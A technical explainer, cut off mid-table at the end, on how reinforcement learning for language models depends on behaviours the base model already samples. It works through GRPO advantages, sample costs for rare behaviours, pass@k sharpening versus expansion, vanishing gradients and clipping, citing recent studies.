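# Why reinforcement learning rarely finds behaviours the base model does not already produce, and how many samples finding them takes

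## How reinforcement learning depends on what the model already produces

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it late in training, after a model has learned from a large body of text. It makes the models more helpful and, increasingly, better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. The training data at this stage is the model's own output, so nobody has to write good answers in advance, as long as a person or a program can score the model's answers.

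Scoring the model's own attempts saves labour, but it makes training depend on what the model already produces. A behaviour that never appears among the attempts never receives a score, so training cannot strengthen it directly. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, seeing it once takes about a million attempts on average. Researchers disagree about how strict this limit is in practice and how best to get around it.

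### A language model as a policy

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write a response, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and is usually written π(y | x) for a prompt x and a response y.

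*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a thermostat, the state is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. For a language model, the state is normally the prompt, and the action is the complete response. A rollout is one complete response, or one complete task attempt if the model is using tools. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning in question begins, whatever training it has already had.

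The model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so no response is strictly impossible. But the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a particular response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, comes up about once in 10^30 draws. A behaviour that requires one exact wording can therefore be far rarer than one that thousands of wordings would satisfy. Training depends on the success rate p, the probability that one rollout on a given prompt shows the target behaviour in any form that earns the reward.

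The reward is a number assigned to a rollout. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second model, which developers train on people's comparisons of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final number and returns 1 if it is 77. When the model writes code, the program runs tests on it.

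Both of these checks give an outcome reward, a single number for the finished response. A process reward scores the intermediate steps, for instance with a model that labels each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. The choice matters most when complete successes are rare, because an outcome reward gives 0 both to a solution that fails at step two and to one that fails at step nine, while a process reward can score them differently. Even with a process reward, training can reinforce only the good steps that appear in the samples.

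### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the average reward. Training software does this through many small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and the policy gradient is the formula for the direction of each change. The average reward on a prompt is the sum, over all possible responses, of π(y | x) times the reward r(y). Nobody can compute a sum over all possible responses. An identity from calculus, ∇π = π · ∇log π, turns its gradient into something that samples can estimate:

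gradient of average reward = average over rollouts of [ r(y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

The factor ∇log π(y | x) gives the direction to move the weights to make the response y more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step. The software samples some rollouts, scores them, updates the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats, often on the same prompts.

The formula averages over the policy's own rollouts, so the update depends on what the policy already produces. With a reward of 0 or 1, a failed rollout adds nothing to the average. In a toy model, a single adjustable number z sets the success rate p through the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand. The average update is therefore about 250 times smaller for the rarer behaviour.

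A real model uses the same billions of weights to produce all its responses, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others that were never sampled, sometimes usefully. The formula guarantees nothing about these side effects, but they are one way training could produce new behaviour.

Trainers rarely use the raw reward. They subtract a baseline, typically an average reward, and the result is called the rollout's advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate of the update much less noisy, and it leaves the expected update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the rollout in question. The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

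### The GRPO advantage, worked for 16 rollouts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a common choice for RLVR. It takes the baseline from the rollouts themselves. The software samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and gives each one

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the usual set-up with an outcome reward, every token of the rollout receives this same number.

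Take a group of 16 in which one rollout succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 0.242. The success gets (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ +3.87. Each failure gets (0 − 0.0625)/0.242 ≈ −0.26, and the fifteen failures together exactly balance the one success. (Software that divides by 15 instead of 16 when it computes the standard deviation arrives at 3.75 and −0.25.)

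If no rollout succeeds, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The model therefore learns nothing about the task from sixteen failures. Some set-ups add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which still applies but only pulls the policy back towards that model. The model also learns nothing from an all-correct group, but in that case it has already found the behaviour. Groups with no successes also occur on prompts that are not very hard. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that at a success rate of one in ten, about 18.5% of 16-rollout groups contain no success.

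GRPO gives a rare success a large weight because it divides by the standard deviation. Some variants omit this division, and a lone success then gets an advantage of only 0.94. Lambert notes that this is a drawback because hard prompts with one or two correct rollouts may be the ones most worth learning from. But the division cannot make rare successes more frequent. In the toy model, it raises the average update for a very rare behaviour to about 3.87 times that of the plain policy gradient, and the update remains proportional to p.

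The large weight that GRPO gives a rare success goes to whatever earned the reward, which may not be the behaviour the developers wanted. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that blind guessing on a four-option question yields about 4 correct rollouts in 16, and that a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a reasoned answer. They classified the problems in MATH-7.5K, a standard training set, and found that 55.95% have a small enough range of possible answers for guessing to matter at least a little. When they replaced GRPO's advantage with one whose size for a success does not depend on how rare success was, a 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.61 over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.24 with GRPO. The success rate measured by the checker can therefore overstate how often a rare behaviour occurs.

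There is some evidence that models perform worse in training when more problems have no correct rollout. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked two GRPO variants over many checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such problems and relative performance. A weaker model will fail more problems outright anyway, so the correlation alone cannot establish that the lack of training signal caused the worse performance.

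### Learning from examples instead

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. Its loss is −log π(y* | x), where y* is the example, and each step raises the probability of that example, however small it was at first. In the toy model, the slope of log p is 1 − p, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of one in a thousand, this slope is 0.999, while the average policy-gradient update is about 0.001. The gap widens as the behaviour gets rarer.

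In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the comparison exact by rewriting SFT as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 for an exact copy of the example and 0 for everything else, and each copy is weighted by 1/π(y* | x). An example with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in a million rollouts and count a million times. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training to this weight. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) cautions that the weight cancels against the sampling probability in expectation, so an unlikely example gets a full-sized update, but the gradient on the model's output scores stays bounded.

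SFT's push on unlikely tokens still seems to do some harm when the aim is general skill in a domain where the model is already fairly competent. Wu and colleagues scaled each token's loss by that token's probability, which removes most of this push. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model then averaged 31.58 on five benchmarks, compared with 18.01 after ordinary SFT and 15.92 before either kind of training. The result is weaker evidence about behaviours that the model lacks altogether.

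Reinforcement learning of the kind described here uses on-policy data, sampled from the model being trained, while SFT normally uses off-policy data from people or other models. SFT can therefore start training a behaviour that the model almost never produces, but it needs an example of that behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise success, but it can't reinforce a behaviour until the model has sampled it.

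### Pass@k, sharpening and expansion

A single attempt gives little information about a rare behaviour, so researchers also measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts succeeds. If each rollout on a prompt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.02, pass@1 is 0.02 and pass@64 is about 0.73. Researchers draw n rollouts, count the c correct ones, and use the standard estimate 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its prompts.

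Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only pass@1, the chance that a single sample succeeds. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that maximising the logarithm of the success rate, the kind of objective SFT uses, is equivalent to following the gradients of pass@k (the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds) for every k, weighted by 1/k. When the success rate is low, most of the gradient comes from the terms beyond pass@1, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out.

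The averages can hide opposite changes on different prompts. Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.05, and training changes them to 0.9 and 0. Pass@1 rises from 0.275 to 0.45, but pass@64 falls from about 0.98 to 0.50 because the model can no longer solve the harder prompt.

Sharpening is a rise in pass@1 without a rise in pass@k at large k, while expansion is a rise in both. A small experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) shows sharpening, with pass@1 rising by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 falling from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall is slight and would equal one problem on a set of 30. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) got both patterns from a single 1-billion-parameter model, depending on whether SFT came before the reinforcement learning.

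Coverage is the probability the base model gives to the responses a good policy would give. On tasks with a checker, pass@k at large k roughly measures coverage, though it also counts correct guesses. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards, as expected if training reinforces successes the model already produces. Training can work even when those successes are rare. One early checkpoint went from about 2% to about 18% pass@1 on grade-school mathematics, but the 18% comes only from runs that improved, and some runs from early checkpoints did not improve at all.

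Researchers draw four conclusions from this dependence. Some hold that reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more likely, so it is limited to what the base model can already produce. Others argue that training on related tasks can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. A third group attributes the difficulty to the search, and expects better ways of choosing what to sample to reduce the number of samples needed. Others think a sufficiently rare behaviour must first be shown to the model, through examples, hints or partial solutions, before reinforcement learning can strengthen it.

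## What a rare behaviour costs in samples

The most basic cost is the wait for a first success. Suppose each rollout on a prompt shows the target behaviour with probability p, and the policy stays the same in the meantime. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the first success takes 1/p rollouts on average. That average hides a wide spread. When p is small, (1 − p)^(1/p) is close to 0.37, so about 37% of searches have still found nothing after 1/p rollouts. For a 95% chance of at least one success, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p. (The same rule puts an upper limit on p when no success has appeared.)

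Training software samples rollouts in batches. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a typical large batch of 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts.

| Success rate p | Average rollouts to first success | Rollouts for a 95% chance | Average batches to first success | Batches for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
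| 10^-2 | 100 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^-3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^-4 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 10^-5 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 13 | 37 |
| 10^-6 | 1 million | 3 million | 123 | 366 |
| 10^-7 | 10 million | 30 million | 1,220 | 3,660 |
| 10^-8 | 100 million | 300 million | 12,200 | 36,600 |

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. That makes about 5.3 million rollouts. If a behaviour's probability had stayed at one in a million per rollout throughout training, it would have appeared about five times. At one in ten million, it would have had a 41% chance of appearing at least once.

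The batch columns assume that the behaviour is equally likely on all 512 prompts, which is rarely true. If one prompt has a success rate of one in a thousand and the other 511 have one in a million, the first supplies about two thirds of the successes. If the behaviour can occur on only one prompt, with p = 10^-3, the first success would take about 2,000 batches on average, rather than the 1 given in the table. This is because Yu and colleagues' training set has about 17,000 prompts, so each prompt appears about once every 33 batches and gets 16 rollouts each time.

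### How length multiplies the cost

Longer tasks use more tokens per rollout. Yu and colleagues allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, so a million rollouts could use about 20 billion tokens.

Length matters much more through its effect on p. If a task has twenty decisions, the model gets each right half the time, and one mistake ruins the result, the success rate is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The first success then takes about a million rollouts on average. If a checker can judge each decision separately and the model can retry only that decision, each decision takes two tries on average, so the whole task takes about 40 samples. Each sample covers only one decision, so together they contain about as much text as two full rollouts.

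In general, if each of n decisions succeeds with probability q, finding the behaviour takes 1/q^n rollouts without checks and n/q short samples with them. The number of rollouts without checks falls steeply as q rises. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the million rollouts to about 27,000, and at q = 0.9 the task takes about 8. A modest improvement at each step may therefore be enough to find a behaviour that had seemed too rare.

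Real decisions are rarely independent. A model can often recover from a mistake, which makes success more likely than q^n, or a single misconception can cause errors at every step. Retries also save samples only if there is a reliable checker for each decision, and many tasks have none.

### How long learning takes

Sampling a success does not finish the job, because training then has to make the behaviour common. The toy model from the previous section, in which a single number z sets the success rate p, shows how long this takes. It is the two-outcome case of softmax, the function that turns a language model's output scores into probabilities. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is p, and the policy gradient moves z at a speed equal to the slope of p:

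dz/dt = p(1 − p)

The success rate itself changes at that speed multiplied by the same slope again:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · dz/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Here t counts updates, scaled by the step size. For small p the speed is about p², so a behaviour that is ten times rarer grows a hundred times more slowly. Integrating 1/(p²(1 − p)²) from a starting rate p₀ up to one half gives the learning time:

T = (1 − 2p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

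For small p₀, this time is close to 1/p₀. About half of it passes before p doubles, so a plot of average reward would look flat for most of the run and then climb steeply.

The waiting time and the learning time are both about 1/p because successes are rare. In the formula for dz/dt, the factor p is how often a success arrives, and 1 − p is the size of the update from each success. When p is small, each update is almost as large as it can be, but updates are infrequent. If each success raises z by a step of η, it multiplies a small p by about e^η and shortens the next wait by the same factor. The waits add up to about 1/(p₀(1 − e^(−η))) rollouts. With a step of 0.1 and a behaviour that starts at one in a million, this is about 10.5 million rollouts, roughly ten times as many as the first success takes.

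GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a 0 or 1 reward is √(p(1 − p)). If the software knew this quantity exactly, z would move at the speed √(p(1 − p)) and p at the speed (p(1 − p))^(3/2). The learning time would then be

T = 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) ≈ 2/√p₀

which is about 2,000 instead of a million for a behaviour that starts at one in a million. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this idealised version of GRPO maximises 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. That function is very steep near zero, so hard prompts count for more.

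But the software has to estimate the standard deviation from the group, and at p = 10^-3 about 98% of groups of 16 contain no success and so contribute nothing to learning. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups shows that when p is far below 1/16, the speed-up is only the constant factor of 3.87 from the previous section, and the learning time again grows as 1/p. Getting the full speed-up at p = 10^-6 would take groups of roughly a million rollouts.

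The next table shows how long the toy model takes to reach a success rate of one half. The last column shows the time with SFT on an example of the behaviour, using the same step size.

| Starting rate | Plain policy gradient | Exact standard deviation | Groups of 16 | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 108 | 20 | 33 | 5.6 |
| 10^-3 | 1,013 | 63 | 270 | 7.9 |
| 10^-4 | 10,000 | 200 | 2,600 | 10 |
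| 10^-6 | 1 million | 2,000 | 258,000 | 15 |

SFT is fast because its learning time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p₀. Davis and Recht describe a way to get the same speed without being given an example, in which the trainer samples until a correct response appears and then trains on it. Each update follows the gradient of log p, as in SFT, but needs 1/p rollouts. Adding up the rollouts over the whole run gives the same integral as before, that of 1/(p²(1 − p)²), so the trainer makes far fewer updates but samples just as many rollouts.

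Formal lower bounds on the number of samples also depend on how much probability the base model gives to good responses. The toy model leaves out training on other prompts, which could shorten both waits.

### Vanishing gradients in real models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result that holds for any language model with a softmax output. For a given prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1,

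size of expected gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how strongly the weights can move the model's output scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. If nearly all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero.

This is because probabilities sum to 1, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. If they all earn the same reward, the average reward doesn't change. When σ is small, responses with an unusual reward are improbable, so they add little, and the contributions of the rest nearly cancel. This holds whatever the average reward is, so a model that always earns the same mediocre score improves no more than one that always fails.

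For a 0 or 1 reward and a small p, σ is about √p. When p is one in a million, σ^(2/3) is 0.01, while the slope in the toy model is 0.000001. The theorem therefore gives a loose upper limit, and real gradients can be much smaller. In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues also proved that reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/σ² to get a prompt right, while SFT takes at most on the order of ln(1/σ). Since σ² is close to p, these results match the plain policy gradient and SFT columns of the table.

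They then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation. One of these was NarrativeQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage. Before fine-tuning, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its responses all scored about equally badly. On this dataset, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward (σ) and how much its reward changed in training was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. On IMDB, a set of film reviews where most low-σ prompts already scored well, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

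Razin and colleagues ruled out the possibility that these correlations arose because the software failed to sample good responses to the low-σ prompts. They used classification tasks with only a handful of possible answers, so that they could compute the expected gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label that, for some inputs, was not among them. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, whereas SFT learned them quickly. In such cases a better estimate of the gradient would not help, because the gradient itself is tiny.

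A larger learning rate enlarges the updates from all prompts alike, so the low-σ prompts still contribute very little relative to the others. The researchers tried several larger learning rates, higher sampling temperatures, and a bonus for more varied output. None of these beat the default settings on the three affected datasets, though a brief round of SFT beforehand did help. The models were small by current standards and were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that does not give rare successes the extra weight that GRPO does.

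### Clipping and unlikely tokens

Even after a successful rollout, a common safeguard called clipping limits how fast the probabilities of that rollout's unlikely tokens can rise. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so trainers often use one batch for several updates. Yu and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of 8,192 rollouts. As the updates go on, the policy moves away from the one that produced the batch, and GRPO borrows clipping from PPO to limit this drift. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. If the token has a positive advantage and the ratio passes 1 + ε, the token stops contributing to the update.

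The clipping parameter ε is usually 0.2. Yu and colleagues point out that a token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012 per batch, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. In their training, the tokens that hit the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2. *DCPO* (2025) reports that after about 60 training steps, some 95% of the tokens generated by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had a probability above 0.9, so clipping could not stop them from rising.

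Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. Their score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 36 to 38. Later, they replaced groups of answers that were all correct or all incorrect with more informative groups, and the score rose from 42 to 50. They added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. *UP* (2026) argues that even the higher limit stifles exploration, since a token with probability 0.01 can still gain only 0.0028 per batch.

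Clipping seems to hold back rare behaviour less than the shortage of successful samples does. If a token's probability grows by 20% per batch, it rises from 0.01 to one half in 22 batches, and from one in a million to one half in 72. With the higher limit, these become 16 and 54 batches. The limit also applies to each token separately, so if a response depends on twenty unlikely tokens and each becomes 20% likelier, the whole response becomes 38 times as likely. But this growth requires new successes in batch after batch, and when the chance of success is one in a million, the first takes 123 batches on average.

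*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping imposes no limit when the trainer makes one update per batch, because the old and new policies are then identical. Heavy clipping need not slow training either. The algorithm in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which clips whole responses, discards about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still trains more efficiently.

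### How much a reward can teach

Information theory gives another way to measure the cost. The average information in a reward of 0 or 1, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information per reward is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates it for groups of 8 rollouts: a group with four successes carries 1 bit per rollout, and a group with one success carries 0.54. The average falls to about 0.011 bits at a success rate of one in a thousand and 0.00002 bits at one in a million. At one in a million, nearly all rollouts are predictable failures, although the rare success carries about 20 bits.

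The philosopher Toby Ord used this kind of accounting in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model learns from every token by trying to predict it from the preceding text. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit per attempt. Reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they get less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on long tasks, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

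These figures assume a success rate of 50%, where each reward carries the most information. At a success rate of one in a million, a reward carries on average about 1/47,000 as much. Ord's calculation can therefore greatly overestimate how much information reinforcement learning gets when the behaviour is rare.

But the calculation counts bits about the reward, not how much the model usefully learns. Ord acknowledges that his numbers are upper limits, that partial rewards could raise them, and that much of what pretraining teaches is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A reward bit can also be worthless, if the rollout failed only because the answer was in the wrong format. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) makes the general point that a learner may not be able to use the information it receives.

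Reinforcement learning works much better than the bit count suggests. A July 2026 blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, observes that it often produces strong gains within ten updates, which is at most about 82,000 bits even with batches of 8,192. The post speculates that these few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern details that don't affect the outcome. It adds that SFT on a model's own successful rollouts usually does worse than policy gradient, even though SFT has a training signal on every token. It gives no measurements for either claim.

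Better evidence comes from experiments that limit how much a model can store. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a 7-billion-parameter model and trained only 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in all. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The reinforcement learning run scored about 90,000 rollouts, but the update could hold only 208 bits, so the improvement needed a tiny fraction of the bits available from those rollouts. Morris and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling separates signal from noise, because features of a response that matter to the reward keep appearing with high rewards while the rest average out. SFT on an example solution has no such signal to show which tokens matter.

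The 15-point gain may partly reflect how the model was prompted or scored, because the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in another table of the same paper. The gain on harder problems is more convincing. Training the 13 numbers raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all its weights raised it to 55.2%. Thinking Machines likewise found that, in reinforcement learning, training a small set of added weights matched full training. They had predicted this because, by their count, the rewards in one of their runs provided at most 320,000 bits.

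So Ord's ratio of a million to one is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning can improve a model, though a better one to what happens when p is tiny. Morris and colleagues' model already solved most of the GSM8K problems before training, so almost every group contained a success to learn from. A few hundred bits were enough to make it more reliable, but this is weak evidence of how many rollouts it takes to find something new. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts, a single success carries about 20 bits, which is in principle enough to pick that behaviour out from the alternatives, but it takes a million or so rollouts to get that success. According to the July blog post, which is optimistic about sparse rewards, a model still needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning begins.

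## The case that training only makes existing behaviour more likely

On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model give its good responses more often but adds no new ones. The training objective itself lends the view some support. Many trainers add a penalty for drifting from the base model, and with that penalty the best possible policy π has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(y))

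Here π₀ is the base model, r is the reward, and β grows as the penalty weakens. With a reward of 0 or 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by e^β. A factor of 1,000 raises a success rate of one in a thousand to one half, and a rate of one in a million to one in a thousand. Correct responses keep the same probabilities relative to each other. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches what you would get by sampling repeatedly from the base model and discarding every failure.

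*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives this form and adds two theorems about responses that the base model hardly ever gives. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who rewrote SFT as a policy gradient.) The first theorem is that a response with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. A language model never assigns exactly zero, so the second theorem covers responses merely too rare to appear in training. The probability of such a response can grow by at most a factor of e^(2ηTK), where T is its length in tokens, K the number of updates and η the step size. This limit is very loose. For 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of 0.00001, it allows growth by a factor of 485 million. The proof also assumes that training can adjust each of the model's output scores separately, but in a real model, training on one prompt can change the responses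 to another. The theorems therefore do not rule out new behaviour, and the case depends mainly on experiments.

### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion). These base models had had no SFT, and other groups had already trained versions of them with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on small sets of competition problems.

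The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but still fell behind at higher k. The programming and visual tests showed the same pattern, although the base models in those tests had already undergone SFT.

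Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without SFT. They used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested the model on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The table gives the results with GRPO, in per cent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
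|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The curves had not always crossed by k = 256. Of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues compared, three finished 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six finished slightly above it on MATH500. The narrowing became clear only with further training. Training also achieved only part of the possible gain from sharpening. The highest pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems was 28.3%, while the base model could solve 69.1% of them in 256 tries.

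If training only makes existing behaviour more likely, the trained model should solve few problems that the base model can't. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On 51 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

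Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is 1 if a model is certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less expected. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the most typical of the base model's own. This is weak evidence that the base model would have found them, because a long solution can be routine almost throughout and still depend on one or two very unlikely steps. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on olympiad problems that only the trained model had solved. Its solutions had a perplexity of 1.52 under the starting model and 1.32 under the trained one, which they take as a sign that training had amplified solutions that were already possible but unlikely under the starting model. Over 1,000 tokens, however, that gap makes a particular solution about 10^61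 times less likely under the starting model than under the trained one, though other wordings of the same idea may be more likely.

Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, where the distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they measured. DeepSeek had made this 7-billion-parameter model by applying SFT to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using solutions from its much stronger reasoning model, R1. So later training does not have to narrow what a model can solve, and pass@k can detect an expansion. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning method, though, since the distilled model also had a stronger model's solutions to learn from.

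### Lucky guesses and lost variety

A model can reach a correct final answer by guessing, and this becomes more likely as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of samples. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, while the trained model had sound solutions for 23 of its 25. On AIME, after they removed the problems that looked easy to guess, the base model had sound solutions for 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. The counts are small, but they give no sign that guessing explains the base model's lead. The base model also overtook the trained model as k grew in programming, where a wild guess almost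 never passes a full set of tests.

It is harder to rule out that the trained model reasons better but scores lower on pass@k at large k because its answers are less varied than the base model's. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

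That test matches randomness from token to token, but a model can word its reasoning in more ways and still arrive at fewer answers. Wu and colleagues measured the randomness of tokens and of final answers separately, using entropy, which is zero when an outcome is certain and rises as more outcomes become likely. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, token entropy rose from 0.44 in the starting model to 0.52, while the entropy of final answers over 32 samples fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both measures fell in the other trained models.

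As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, some of the fall in answer entropy reflects higher accuracy. ProRL's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and answer entropy is zero when a model always gives the one right answer to a problem. The rest of the fall matters little to a user who samples once, but it matters for further reinforcement learning, which cannot reward a solution that the model has stopped producing.

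### Longer runs and thousands of samples

Yue and colleagues' training runs were small. Each used about 460,000 rollouts (450 steps, 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt), less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They also repeated the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 300 and 450, pass@1 rose by 8.9 points on the training problems but only 1.2 on the test problems, so some of the narrowing may come from overfitting to a small training set. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a much larger run would change the result.

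Wu and colleagues tested models from longer training runs and drew many more samples, 4,096 or 8,192 for each mathematics problem and at least 1,024 for each other problem. All the starting models had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows how many problems were solved at least once by both models (kept), only by the trained model (gained), only by the starting model (lost), or by neither.

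| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
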